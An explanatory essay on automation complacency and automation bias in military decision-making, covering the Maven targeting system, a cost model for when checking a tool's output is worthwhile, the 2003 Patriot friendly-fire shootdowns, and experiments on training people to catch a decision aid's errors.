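# Training and fallback procedures against automation complacency in military decision-making

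## Decision-support tools, over-reliance and the two ways a tool fails

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Researchers studied it first in cockpits and control rooms, and later in hospitals. It is now a concern for military commanders and their staffs (the officers who gather information, draft plans and follow the fighting for them), because they increasingly act on the output of software that is usually right. Armed forces respond with training that makes people check, courses on AI, exercises in which the software works badly or not at all, and paper methods for when the network goes down. Whether any of these helps depends a good deal on how the software fails.

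A decision-support tool is software that gives a human decision-maker information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the decision to the human. This includes software that forecasts fuel needs and software that lists buildings to bomb. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) list targeting, routing forces, allocating supplies and prioritizing medical care among the jobs that such tools already help with.

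### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military's main decision-support tool is the Maven Smart System, an AI-supported platform for intelligence, planning and targeting. The government owns it and the data company Palantir builds it. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

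In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. Computer-vision models, which are programs that recognise objects in images, search the video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts review these labels and confirm or reject them. A user who picks a detection can then call up a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. The system also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former chief technology officer of the Maven programme has said that they can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts work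 out possible courses of action.

A person decides at least twice, when confirming the label and when ordering the strike, but these decisions may involve little judgment. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan understood from talks with Palantir in May 2026 that users can automate parts of the software until a human only approves the target and the system connects everything else between the sensor and the weapon. Errors can also carry forward, because the system ranks weapons on the assumption that the label is correct. If a tractor is labelled as a rocket launcher, the system recommends an aircraft suited to striking a rocket launcher.

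The tool has spread fast and is replacing older ways of working. According to CSIS, it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number above 100,000 by September 2026. In Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that an October 2026 agreement opened it to every Marine Corps command, and that the Marines had already replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

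The attraction of decision-support tools is speed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 people. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". These figures neither support nor refute the claim about rigor and judgment, because they cover the number of targets and staff, not the share of detections or strikes that were correct.

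### Complacency, bias, aversion and calibrated trust

Suppose an intelligence officer on the night shift at a brigade headquarters has to open the drone clip behind every vehicle that the tool detects. After three weeks in which the tool makes no mistakes, she opens one clip in twenty and confirms the rest from the list. If the list goes to the artillery, this is automation complacency. It is still complacency if she is lucky and never lets an error through, because the fault is that she checks too little.

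Automation bias is giving a tool's output more weight than it deserves when deciding, and it produces errors of two kinds. An omission error is a failure to act because the tool raised no alert: a patrol radios that it can hear engines in a wood, the map shows nothing there, and the watch officer sends no drone. A commission error is acting on the tool's wrong advice: the tool routes a tank company over a bridge, and the planner issues the route although an engineer's note on his desk gives the bridge a load limit well below the weight of a tank. Both men had the contrary evidence in front of them. The intelligence officer had not looked; they had, and they weighed what they saw wrongly. (Writers on the subject do not always keep the two terms apart. Kahn and colleagues, for one, treat reduced monitoring as a part of automation bias.)

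People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a tool's advice even though it is good enough to follow. For example, a brigade supply officer might see the tool's fuel forecast beat his own in nine weeks out of ten, then go back to his spreadsheet for good after the tenth. Kahn and colleagues cite a case with much higher stakes, in which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious of their tools would not have helped that crew, and might have made such an error more likely.

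Calibrated trust is relying on a tool as much as its real accuracy in the task at hand justifies. The supply officer would show it by accepting the forecast as it stood in an ordinary week and working out the figures by hand in the week of a river crossing, for which the tool has no past data. The task matters most in this definition, since a tool may be excellent in open desert and poor in a town. The word "trust" can also mislead, because trust is an attitude while dependence is behaviour, and the correlation between them is often low, according to slides on trust calibration from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. An officer can say in a survey that she distrusts the tool and still confirm its whole list at four in the morning.

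### Why people stop looking

Complacency is usually explained as a problem of attention. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that it appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Manual tasks go wrong immediately if nobody tends them, while the automated task runs without help, so a busy person checks it last. High and steady reliability makes this worse, because every uneventful hour gives the person less reason to check it.

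In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They often missed the system's failures, especially when its reliability had stayed constant. The effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias to attention as well. Someone who already has the tool's answer may look straight at the drone clip and take in very little.

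Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested this account against a wider literature. From 890 papers they kept 40, six of them from health care, in which people used automation that led to errors and could have both verified it and done the task by hand. They agree with Parasuraman and Manzey about the effect of steady accuracy. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite the finding, people consistently made significantly more automation-bias errors when a tool was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for buyers, because making a tool more consistently accurate also makes its users worse at catching the errors that remain. A less accurate tool would not necessarily be better overall, though. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a review centred on health care, note that most research shows better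 performance with decision support than without it, but that people often overlook the new errors it introduces.

Lyell and Coiera disagree with the older view about competing tasks. They found automation bias in people who had a single task, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, when the answer was complicated to verify. They suggest that the mental load of the decision matters, whatever its source. An experiment with electronic prescribing software partly supports them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. The experimenters expected interruptions and task complexity to affect these errors, but neither did. That lack of effect is hard to reconcile with the attentional account and does little to support the load account.

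The evidence is rough because, according to Lyell and Coiera, studies report automation bias in very different ways and few test it for significance against a control condition. Still, over-reliance may persist even when an operator has no competing tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey's account fits a watch officer who has four chat windows open and a briefing at six. A targeting analyst with one file and no distractions faces a different difficulty, because verifying a target requires combining imagery, intercepts and old reports, while accepting the tool's label takes one click.

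### When a skipped check is reasonable

A missed error does not prove that a person was complacent, because even the best policy of checking lets some errors through. Nobody checks everything, or should. A person who does not check a tool's output when it is right 499 times in 500 may be using her time well. The definition of complacency therefore needs a standard for the word "warrant".

A simple one comes from comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability that a given output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the harm if the error goes through, and c the cost of the check. Without a check the expected loss is p × L. With a check it is c, plus the loss from errors that slip past anyway, p × (1 − d) × L. The second sum is smaller than the first exactly when

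p × d × L > c.

If a tool errs once in 500 outputs and a check catches four errors in five, the chance that checking an output will catch an error (p × d) is 0.0016. If each check takes an officer ten minutes, it is worth making only if the loss from an uncaught error (L) exceeds 10 / 0.0016 = 6,250 minutes, which is about 104 hours, or thirteen eight-hour working days.

A wrong supply forecast rarely does that much harm. Suppose it sends out some trucks for nothing and takes 20 staff hours, or 1,200 minutes, to put right. Checking the forecast saves a little under two minutes on average and takes ten, so the officer is right to skip the check, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Now suppose a strike on the wrong building does harm equivalent to 10 million minutes. That is roughly nineteen years of one person's life, which is too low if even one child dies there. The same ten-minute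 check now saves 16,000 minutes on average, and it would still be worth making if the tool erred only once in 700,000 outputs. An officer who skips it before a strike is therefore grossly complacent, even though the tool and its error rate are the same as in the supply case.

The rule is easy to state but harder to apply, because all of its terms vary. The error rate p is an average, so a tool that errs once in 500 outputs overall may err once in 20 in a district its data did not cover, and there the threshold for L falls from 6,250 minutes to 250. Staff also cannot know p without checking. To be 95 percent confident that a tool errs no more than once in 500 outputs, they would have to verify about 1,500 in a row and find no error. An officer who has stopped checking cannot cite the absence of errors as her reason, so some checks are useful for measuring the error rate as well as for catching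 errors.

The value of d depends on where the check gets its information. Looking again at the same blurred image, or querying the same software, may catch almost no errors. With d at 0.1, the harm must exceed 50,000 minutes before ten minutes of checking is worthwhile. For a strike, a low d is a reason to find a better check that draws on a separate source, rather than to skip checking.

In combat, a ten-minute check may give a rocket launcher time to fire, and c should include that harm as well as the officer's time. The number of targets can also overwhelm a staff. Checking 1,000 targets in a day at ten minutes each takes 10,000 minutes, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. That is the size of the entire targeting cell in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises. Analysts may have prepared the files on many of the targets struck in Iran long before, when they had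 time to check them. But a staff that has shrunk because the tool is fast no longer has enough people to check targets at the tool's speed.

The rule also changes how one should interpret the laboratory results. A second task raises c, because time spent checking the gauges is taken from that task. High reliability lowers p. People check less under both conditions, and by this rule they should, so a participant who misses the one failure in a long session has not necessarily been foolish. Complacency would show in checking that does not increase when L rises, as when an officer gives the strike list the same glance as the fuel forecast.

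### Outage and silent error

A decision-support tool can fail through an outage or a silent error. In an outage, the tool or its network visibly stops working. The map freezes, the screens go grey, and everyone in the tent knows within a minute or so. The difficulty is carrying on without the tool. In a silent error, the tool keeps running but gives wrong output with no warning, and the danger is that its users will continue to rely on it.

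AI tends to fail silently. Kahn and colleagues observe that its errors at present often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper for clinicians, describes how this can happen. A usually reliable system meets an input unlike those it was trained on and, without stopping or giving a warning, confidently and wrongly predicts that a tumour is unlikely. The busy doctor then stops considering alternatives. A military equivalent might be a detector that was trained on vehicles in summer and is now used on vehicles under snow.

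Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two failures. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant, some without an aid and others with one that performed perfectly for several trials, long enough for them to depend on it. The aid then failed without warning, giving one group no advice and the other wrong advice. While it worked, the aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and lowered the workload. Losing the advice slowed people down and made them modestly less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. (Wickens and colleagues take the first effect as a sign of complacency and the second as automation bias, a narrower use of both terms.) The comparison may not hold in a headquarters. In the simulator only the advice vanished, and participants could still diagnose the plant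 without it. A military outage may also take away the map, the data and the means of communication, so losing the tool could do much more harm than it did in the laboratory.

Wrong advice can badly mislead even skilled people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced. These figures do not carry over to practice, because the suggestions were made up and were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.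 Still, the readers could see the mammograms the whole time, so they had everything they needed to catch the errors except a reason to doubt the suggestions.

Silent errors can lead to both kinds of automation-bias error. A false detection can prompt users to act when they shouldn't (a commission error), and a missed detection can lead them not to act when they should (an omission error). Omission errors are harder to notice because there is nothing on the screen to question. Some failures also begin as an outage but reach the user as a silent error. If one of 179 data feeds fails and the map keeps showing the last positions it received, the technician is dealing with an outage, but the commander is looking at a map that is wrong. The best-known military case of a system that kept running but was wrong involved American Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down two allied aircraft in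 2003. The 2026 strike at Minab in Iran revived the argument about errors that nobody notices in time.

The measures that armed forces take divide roughly into those against silent errors and those against outages. Training people to check the tool's advice guards against silent errors, especially when instructors use planted errors, which are deliberate mistakes in the tool's output that trainees should catch. AI education has the same aim, since it should teach officers where a tool is likely to go wrong, and it may also reduce aversion by teaching them where it is not. Degraded-mode exercises, in which a unit must continue its task while the tool, its data or its network works badly or not at all, mainly prepare people for outages. So do fallbacks, the prepared methods, often paper and voice radio, that replace the tool while it is down. Soldiers who drill with a dead screen get no practice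 in noticing errors, because the failure is obvious. If the exercise director corrupts the data without telling the unit, however, the exercise is in effect a test with planted errors.

Regular practice of manual skills is the hardest measure to classify because it helps both when a tool is unavailable and when its output is wrong. It works against skill decay, the loss of a trained skill over a period without practice. The obvious reason for it is to prepare for outages, since people who have forgotten a paper method can't fall back on it. But an officer who can no longer plot a route by hand also has no route of her own to compare with the tool's, so her d is close to zero when she checks it.

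## What the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed about crew training

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against ballistic missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies each track, and a crew in a control station watches the results on a screen. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only when an operator authorises it, so until then it is a decision-support tool. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Both shootdowns involved silent errors, in which the screens showed an incoming missile that did not exist.

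### The Tornado and the Hornet

The official account of the earlier shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time (22 March in the official record), a Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at the battery. The crew queried the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly. The rules of engagement allowed the launch as self-defence.

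Several things had already gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types used worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments might not show. The airmen therefore did not know about it and had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The RAF's board of inquiry thought a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified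 it.

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later study of the shootdowns. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody brought a launcher to ready, which gave people time to recheck a target. On 2 April a ballistic-missile track appeared, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic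 interference with the radar. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected location and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, a battery mistook the Hornet itself for a missile and told the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

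The disagreement matters for training. If Hawley is right, the tactical director wanted to keep checking and so was not over-trusting the system, but he did not know well enough what his order would do in the mode the batteries were in. If Central Command is right, operators at three places treated one another's reports as independent confirmation, although both batteries relied on the same kind of radar and software. Teaching crews to be suspicious of the screen might have helped in the second case and done nothing in the first.

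### When the operator becomes a supervisor

Engineers call the Patriot crew's job supervisory control. The operator oversees a machine that does the task, monitoring its reports and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, use a ten-step scale of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. At step ten, it ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to steps five and six, so if the crew does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

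The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that a person supervising an automated system needs more skill than the person who used to do the work. Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events. Operators have to take over when something abnormal has happened, which demands more skill than routine operation did, but they have had less practice because the machine has been doing the job. And if the computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more data, the person can't properly check its decisions as they are made. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

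Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the work of Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During that minute, an operator has to know how the software classifies a track, which harmless objects it may misclassify as missiles, what else is flying nearby, and what each command will do in the current mode. Someone firing the weapon by hand would need to know less. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

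### What Hawley found

In 2004 Vane asked the laboratory to find out what had happened. He was worried about a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". According to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), the team spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate.

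Investigations found that crews could run the system but had little practice in judging whether its output was right. Training aimed to certify soldiers for the duty roster, and instructors measured success by whether a crew carried out the procedure correctly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" for crowding out critical thinking. In such a drill, the crew starts with a track that the computer has already labelled and rehearses the steps that follow, so it never practises deciding that the label is wrong. The RAF board found the same gap. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, but the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms.

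The crews were also inexperienced, partly by the Army's choice. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance was to keep it out of automatic mode, because Hawley and others had found its software unreliable in ambiguous situations. In the 1991 Gulf War, units used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army judged the result a triumph. Over the following years, it staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Routine personnel practice also moved soldiers out of the control station before they became proficient.

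Finally, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the Ministry of Defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, also found that operators had been trained to trust the software. The two findings are not fully independent, because the British and American investigators shared information and Army officers briefed the Board.

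Whether trust was reasonable depends on how many friendly aircraft share the sky with the enemy's missiles. Let F be the number of friendly flights, f the chance that the system takes any one of them for a missile, and M the number of real missiles, assuming it detects them all. The share of its missile warnings that are false is then

f × F / (f × F + M).

The Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two mistaken engagements put f at roughly 1 in 20,000 sorties, which is very low, but the share of warnings that were false was 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 percent. Hawley (2008) called this rate of friendly fire unacceptable in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and f had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2 percent, and a crew could have trusted the screen almost without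 question.

The calculation is crude because it treats a false track caused by interference as if it were a misread aircraft, and it omits any false warnings on which crews held their fire. Including those would raise the share. Still, the calculation shows why operators could find the system reliable in daily use and yet be badly wrong to trust it when the missile symbol appeared. For the checking rule set out earlier, the relevant p was the error rate among missile warnings, which was thousands of times higher than the error rate per flight. The Army had trained its crews for a heavy missile attack that never came. The Board similarly judged Patriot's operating philosophy a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

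Hawley's diagnosis is also supported by his warning to the Army in 1992, in an early draft of *The Human Side of Automation*, against relying on automatic mode. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the draft had predicted everything that later happened. But the draft was unpublished, and the 2005 version already discusses the shootdowns, so readers of that version cannot tell how specific the warning was. As is usual in an inquiry after an accident, the investigators studied only crews who had been trained in one way and had failed. They could not compare them with differently trained crews who had faced the same tracks.

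### The training he wanted and the training the Army gave

Hawley and his co-authors proposed to build expertise in two layers. The first covers the routine job, when everything works. To teach it, they asked for a proper job analysis, realistic scenarios, clear performance standards, qualified instructors, detailed feedback after each session, and enough time for people to reach the standard. They preferred deliberate practice, in which an instructor picks out a weakness and works on it, to free-play exercises, in which crews fight a simulated battle. The second layer, built on the first, is what they call adaptive expertise, the ability to cope when the automation is unreliable or the situation fits no drill. The Defense Science Board wanted simulators that could produce "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", and Hawley later wrote of "tough cases" that stretch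 a trainee's understanding of the system. He thought trust should grow out of such experience and stay specific to the situation, which amounts to calibrated trust.

In 2006, Hawley and colleagues listed how to train people for unreliable automation as one of six unresolved questions that needed research. They were proposing a programme and had no results from one. By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are bad at staying alert and at quickly regaining their grasp of a situation. He also thought simulators were inherently limited, because the extreme situations in which a human is most needed are the hardest to simulate. His doubts carry some weight because he had pressed the Army for better training.

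Hawley thinks the Army's most important change after the shootdowns was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into the training, and taught operators how to query the system for evidence for or against its own classification. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and most of the changes were additions to the old curriculum. Soldiers still left the control station too soon. When the Army tested new versions of the software, errors of the 2003 kind still occurred, especially when the test departed from its script and operators faced something they had not trained for. Hawley's account, from January 2017, gives no numbers, so it doesn't show whether the errors had become rarer. It suggests that crews who practise on known accidents may learn little beyond how to handle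 those accidents.

The quickest remedy in 2003 was to restrict firing rather than retrain crews. After the loss of the Hornet, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during that phase of the war, and by luck no more missiles came. Hawley thinks the restriction took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission.

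### Patriot and Aegis

Comparing the Army with a service that has similar equipment but different habits can help test whether training and organisation made the difference. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air-defence system. Both systems can leave identification to the operators or do it automatically. Both can also pick out threats for a human to engage, and can fire on their own unless a human intervenes.

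The Army and Navy governed these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and rote training and the memory of 1991 also pushed crews towards it. In at least one of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong identification. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even while Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and tells sailors that their training never ends. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system and the Navy favoured the human, and that such choices can create or prevent automation bias in an organisation.

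This is thin evidence about training. The evidence on the Army comes from inquiries that looked for faults after fatal accidents. The evidence on the Navy comes largely from its doctrine and manuals, which may differ from what crews did. The Navy manual is also less reassuring than it sounds. It advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer IFF, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is how the crew that killed the two men in the Tornado reasoned.

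The comparison also makes the equipment seem more alike than it is. Aegis crews can switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks separately, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence it. The Army had adapted Patriot's logic from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft. Training might have taught crews that the criteria Patriot used to classify a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, but engineers would have had to narrow them.

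Patriot's mission in Iraq also favored automatic mode. It had no assigned role against aircraft and was there to stop ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to run the engagement by hand, so crews could prefer automatic mode without any special faith in machines. By contrast, a Navy crew that routinely tracks aircraft gets daily practice in telling them apart. The Board also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to anyone who might correct it. So d, the chance that a check catches the error, may have been low even if the crew was willing to check. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the one obvious check was IFF, which gave a misleading result.

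Rules of engagement could explain as much as training does. The battery fired on the Tornado because the rules let it defend itself on its own judgment. The RAF board listed those rules as a contributory cause, along with the classification criteria, the missing codes, the aircraft's IFF fault, the routing of aircraft and the crew's training. It also concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board likewise listed IFF and poor sharing of information ahead of Patriot's operating philosophy among the shortfalls it found. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, recalled that joint tests had exposed trouble in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

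The Navy has had such accidents too, despite its approach. Kahn and colleagues themselves point to the USS Vincennes, whose crew went against correct information from Aegis. In December 2024, a month after their report came out, another Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting. Both aviators ejected safely. The cruiser also narrowly missed a second F/A-18, Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos*. A handful of accidents in each service, with no count of how often each system tracked a friendly aircraft, can't establish which service is safer, let alone why.

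The comparison supports only the conclusion that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that neither way rules out disaster. Kahn and colleagues claim little more. Training was probably one cause of the Tornado's loss, since a crew taught to expect false alarms might have waited the few seconds that mattered. Training was also the last safeguard after several others had failed. Measuring its effect would require giving crews the same equipment, mission and rules, training only some of them to question what the screen shows, and then testing them all with a false missile alarm.

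## Training people to check the tool's advice

Psychologists have run a similar experiment with engineering students and a simulated space capsule instead of soldiers and a Patriot battery. All the students used the same decision aid, but only some saw it fail early on. It later gave all of them wrong advice. Other experiments tested whether people catch more of a tool's errors when they have to answer for the result, when a colleague works beside them, or when they decide for themselves before seeing its advice. All these methods are meant to help people catch silent errors.

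### Letting trainees see the tool fail

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used much the same simulated task in several studies. The participant watches a life-support system that normally keeps the air in a space capsule breathable automatically. Now and then a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm comes on, and a decision aid names the fault. The participant can order the repair at once or first check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading appears only after a mouse click and vanishes after ten seconds, so the experimenters can compare the readings a person looked at with those needed to verify the diagnosis, instead of inferring from errors how much the person checked. To keep participants busy, the experimenters also have them log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

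In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on this task. One group was only told that the aid could fail. The other also received a few false diagnoses during training, and afterwards verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not perfectly. It is much less clear whether this group also made fewer commission errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of the participants, or five people, followed a false diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show an effect of the training unless all five came from the same group.

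Such training also seems to help mainly with the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different kind of failure with 24 students. For half of them, the aid did not report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had done at spotting faults. In the test, these students looked at about a third more readings than the others while the system seemed to be working normally. When the aid first missed a fault, 18 percent of them failed to notice, compared with 80 percent of the students who had only heard a warning. But the aid's last diagnosis in the test was false, and 74 percent of the participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In earlier data that Bahner and colleagues cite, people who had experienced false diagnoses verified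 diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was not reporting a fault.

If this holds in a headquarters, an analyst who practises on tractors that the tool has mislabelled as rocket launchers will learn to question labels, but she may not learn to search a wood where the map shows nothing. Her instructors would have to plant missed detections as well as false ones, and probably bad weapon rankings.

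When the aid missed a second fault, the gap between the groups had nearly closed: 22 percent of the students who had only been warned failed to notice, compared with 18 percent of the others. The warned group had apparently learned from one miss in the test what the others had learned in training. The training therefore gave people a head start over those who had to learn from a real failure, which is valuable in a headquarters, where the first real failure may kill someone.

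The largest of these experiments comes closest to measuring the effect on commission errors. Manzey and colleagues had 88 students work with an aid that gave a false diagnosis at the end and, for half of them, also gave one at the beginning. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the later false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. A difference that large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty.

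The total combines students who had used the aid for different lengths of time. Among those who had received five correct diagnoses before the final false one, the early failure seemed to help a great deal. None of 22 followed the false diagnosis, against six of 22 without the early failure. Among those who had received twenty correct diagnoses over about two hours, the figures were nearly the same, at two of 22 and three of 22. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and with so few errors the contrast may be due to chance. But a staff that has used a tool for months is more like the students in the long session, where the evidence that an early failure reduces errors is weakest.

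The checking records are more encouraging. In the long session, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, against 92.0 percent for the rest, and the gap lasted the whole session. Their trust in the aid, self-rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. A commander who wants to know if training has worn off should therefore look at what people check rather than ask how much they trust the tool.

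The simulator also gave feedback that officers often don't get in war. If a participant orders the wrong repair, the warning light stays red. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building may see only that it was destroyed and count the strike as a success. In training, an instructor therefore has to reveal each planted error, because a trainee who misses one and is never told won't know the tool was wrong.

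### Looking without seeing

More checking does not help if people don't take in what they see. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students an aid for diagnosing faults and had 14 others work by hand. Before the test, they warned the students with the aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, although 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students working by hand got it right.

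Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, which suggests that they were still carrying out the check but did not notice the contradiction.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation at that point and asked people what they had just seen. Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been far below normal. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could not give a clear reason.

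A headquarters that counts how often analysts open the drone clip would therefore record some useless checks as good ones. A better rule would require the analyst to write down something she could learn only from the clip, such as the number of vehicles or which way they face, before the software lets her confirm the label. The Berlin experiments did not test such a rule, though it follows naturally from their results.

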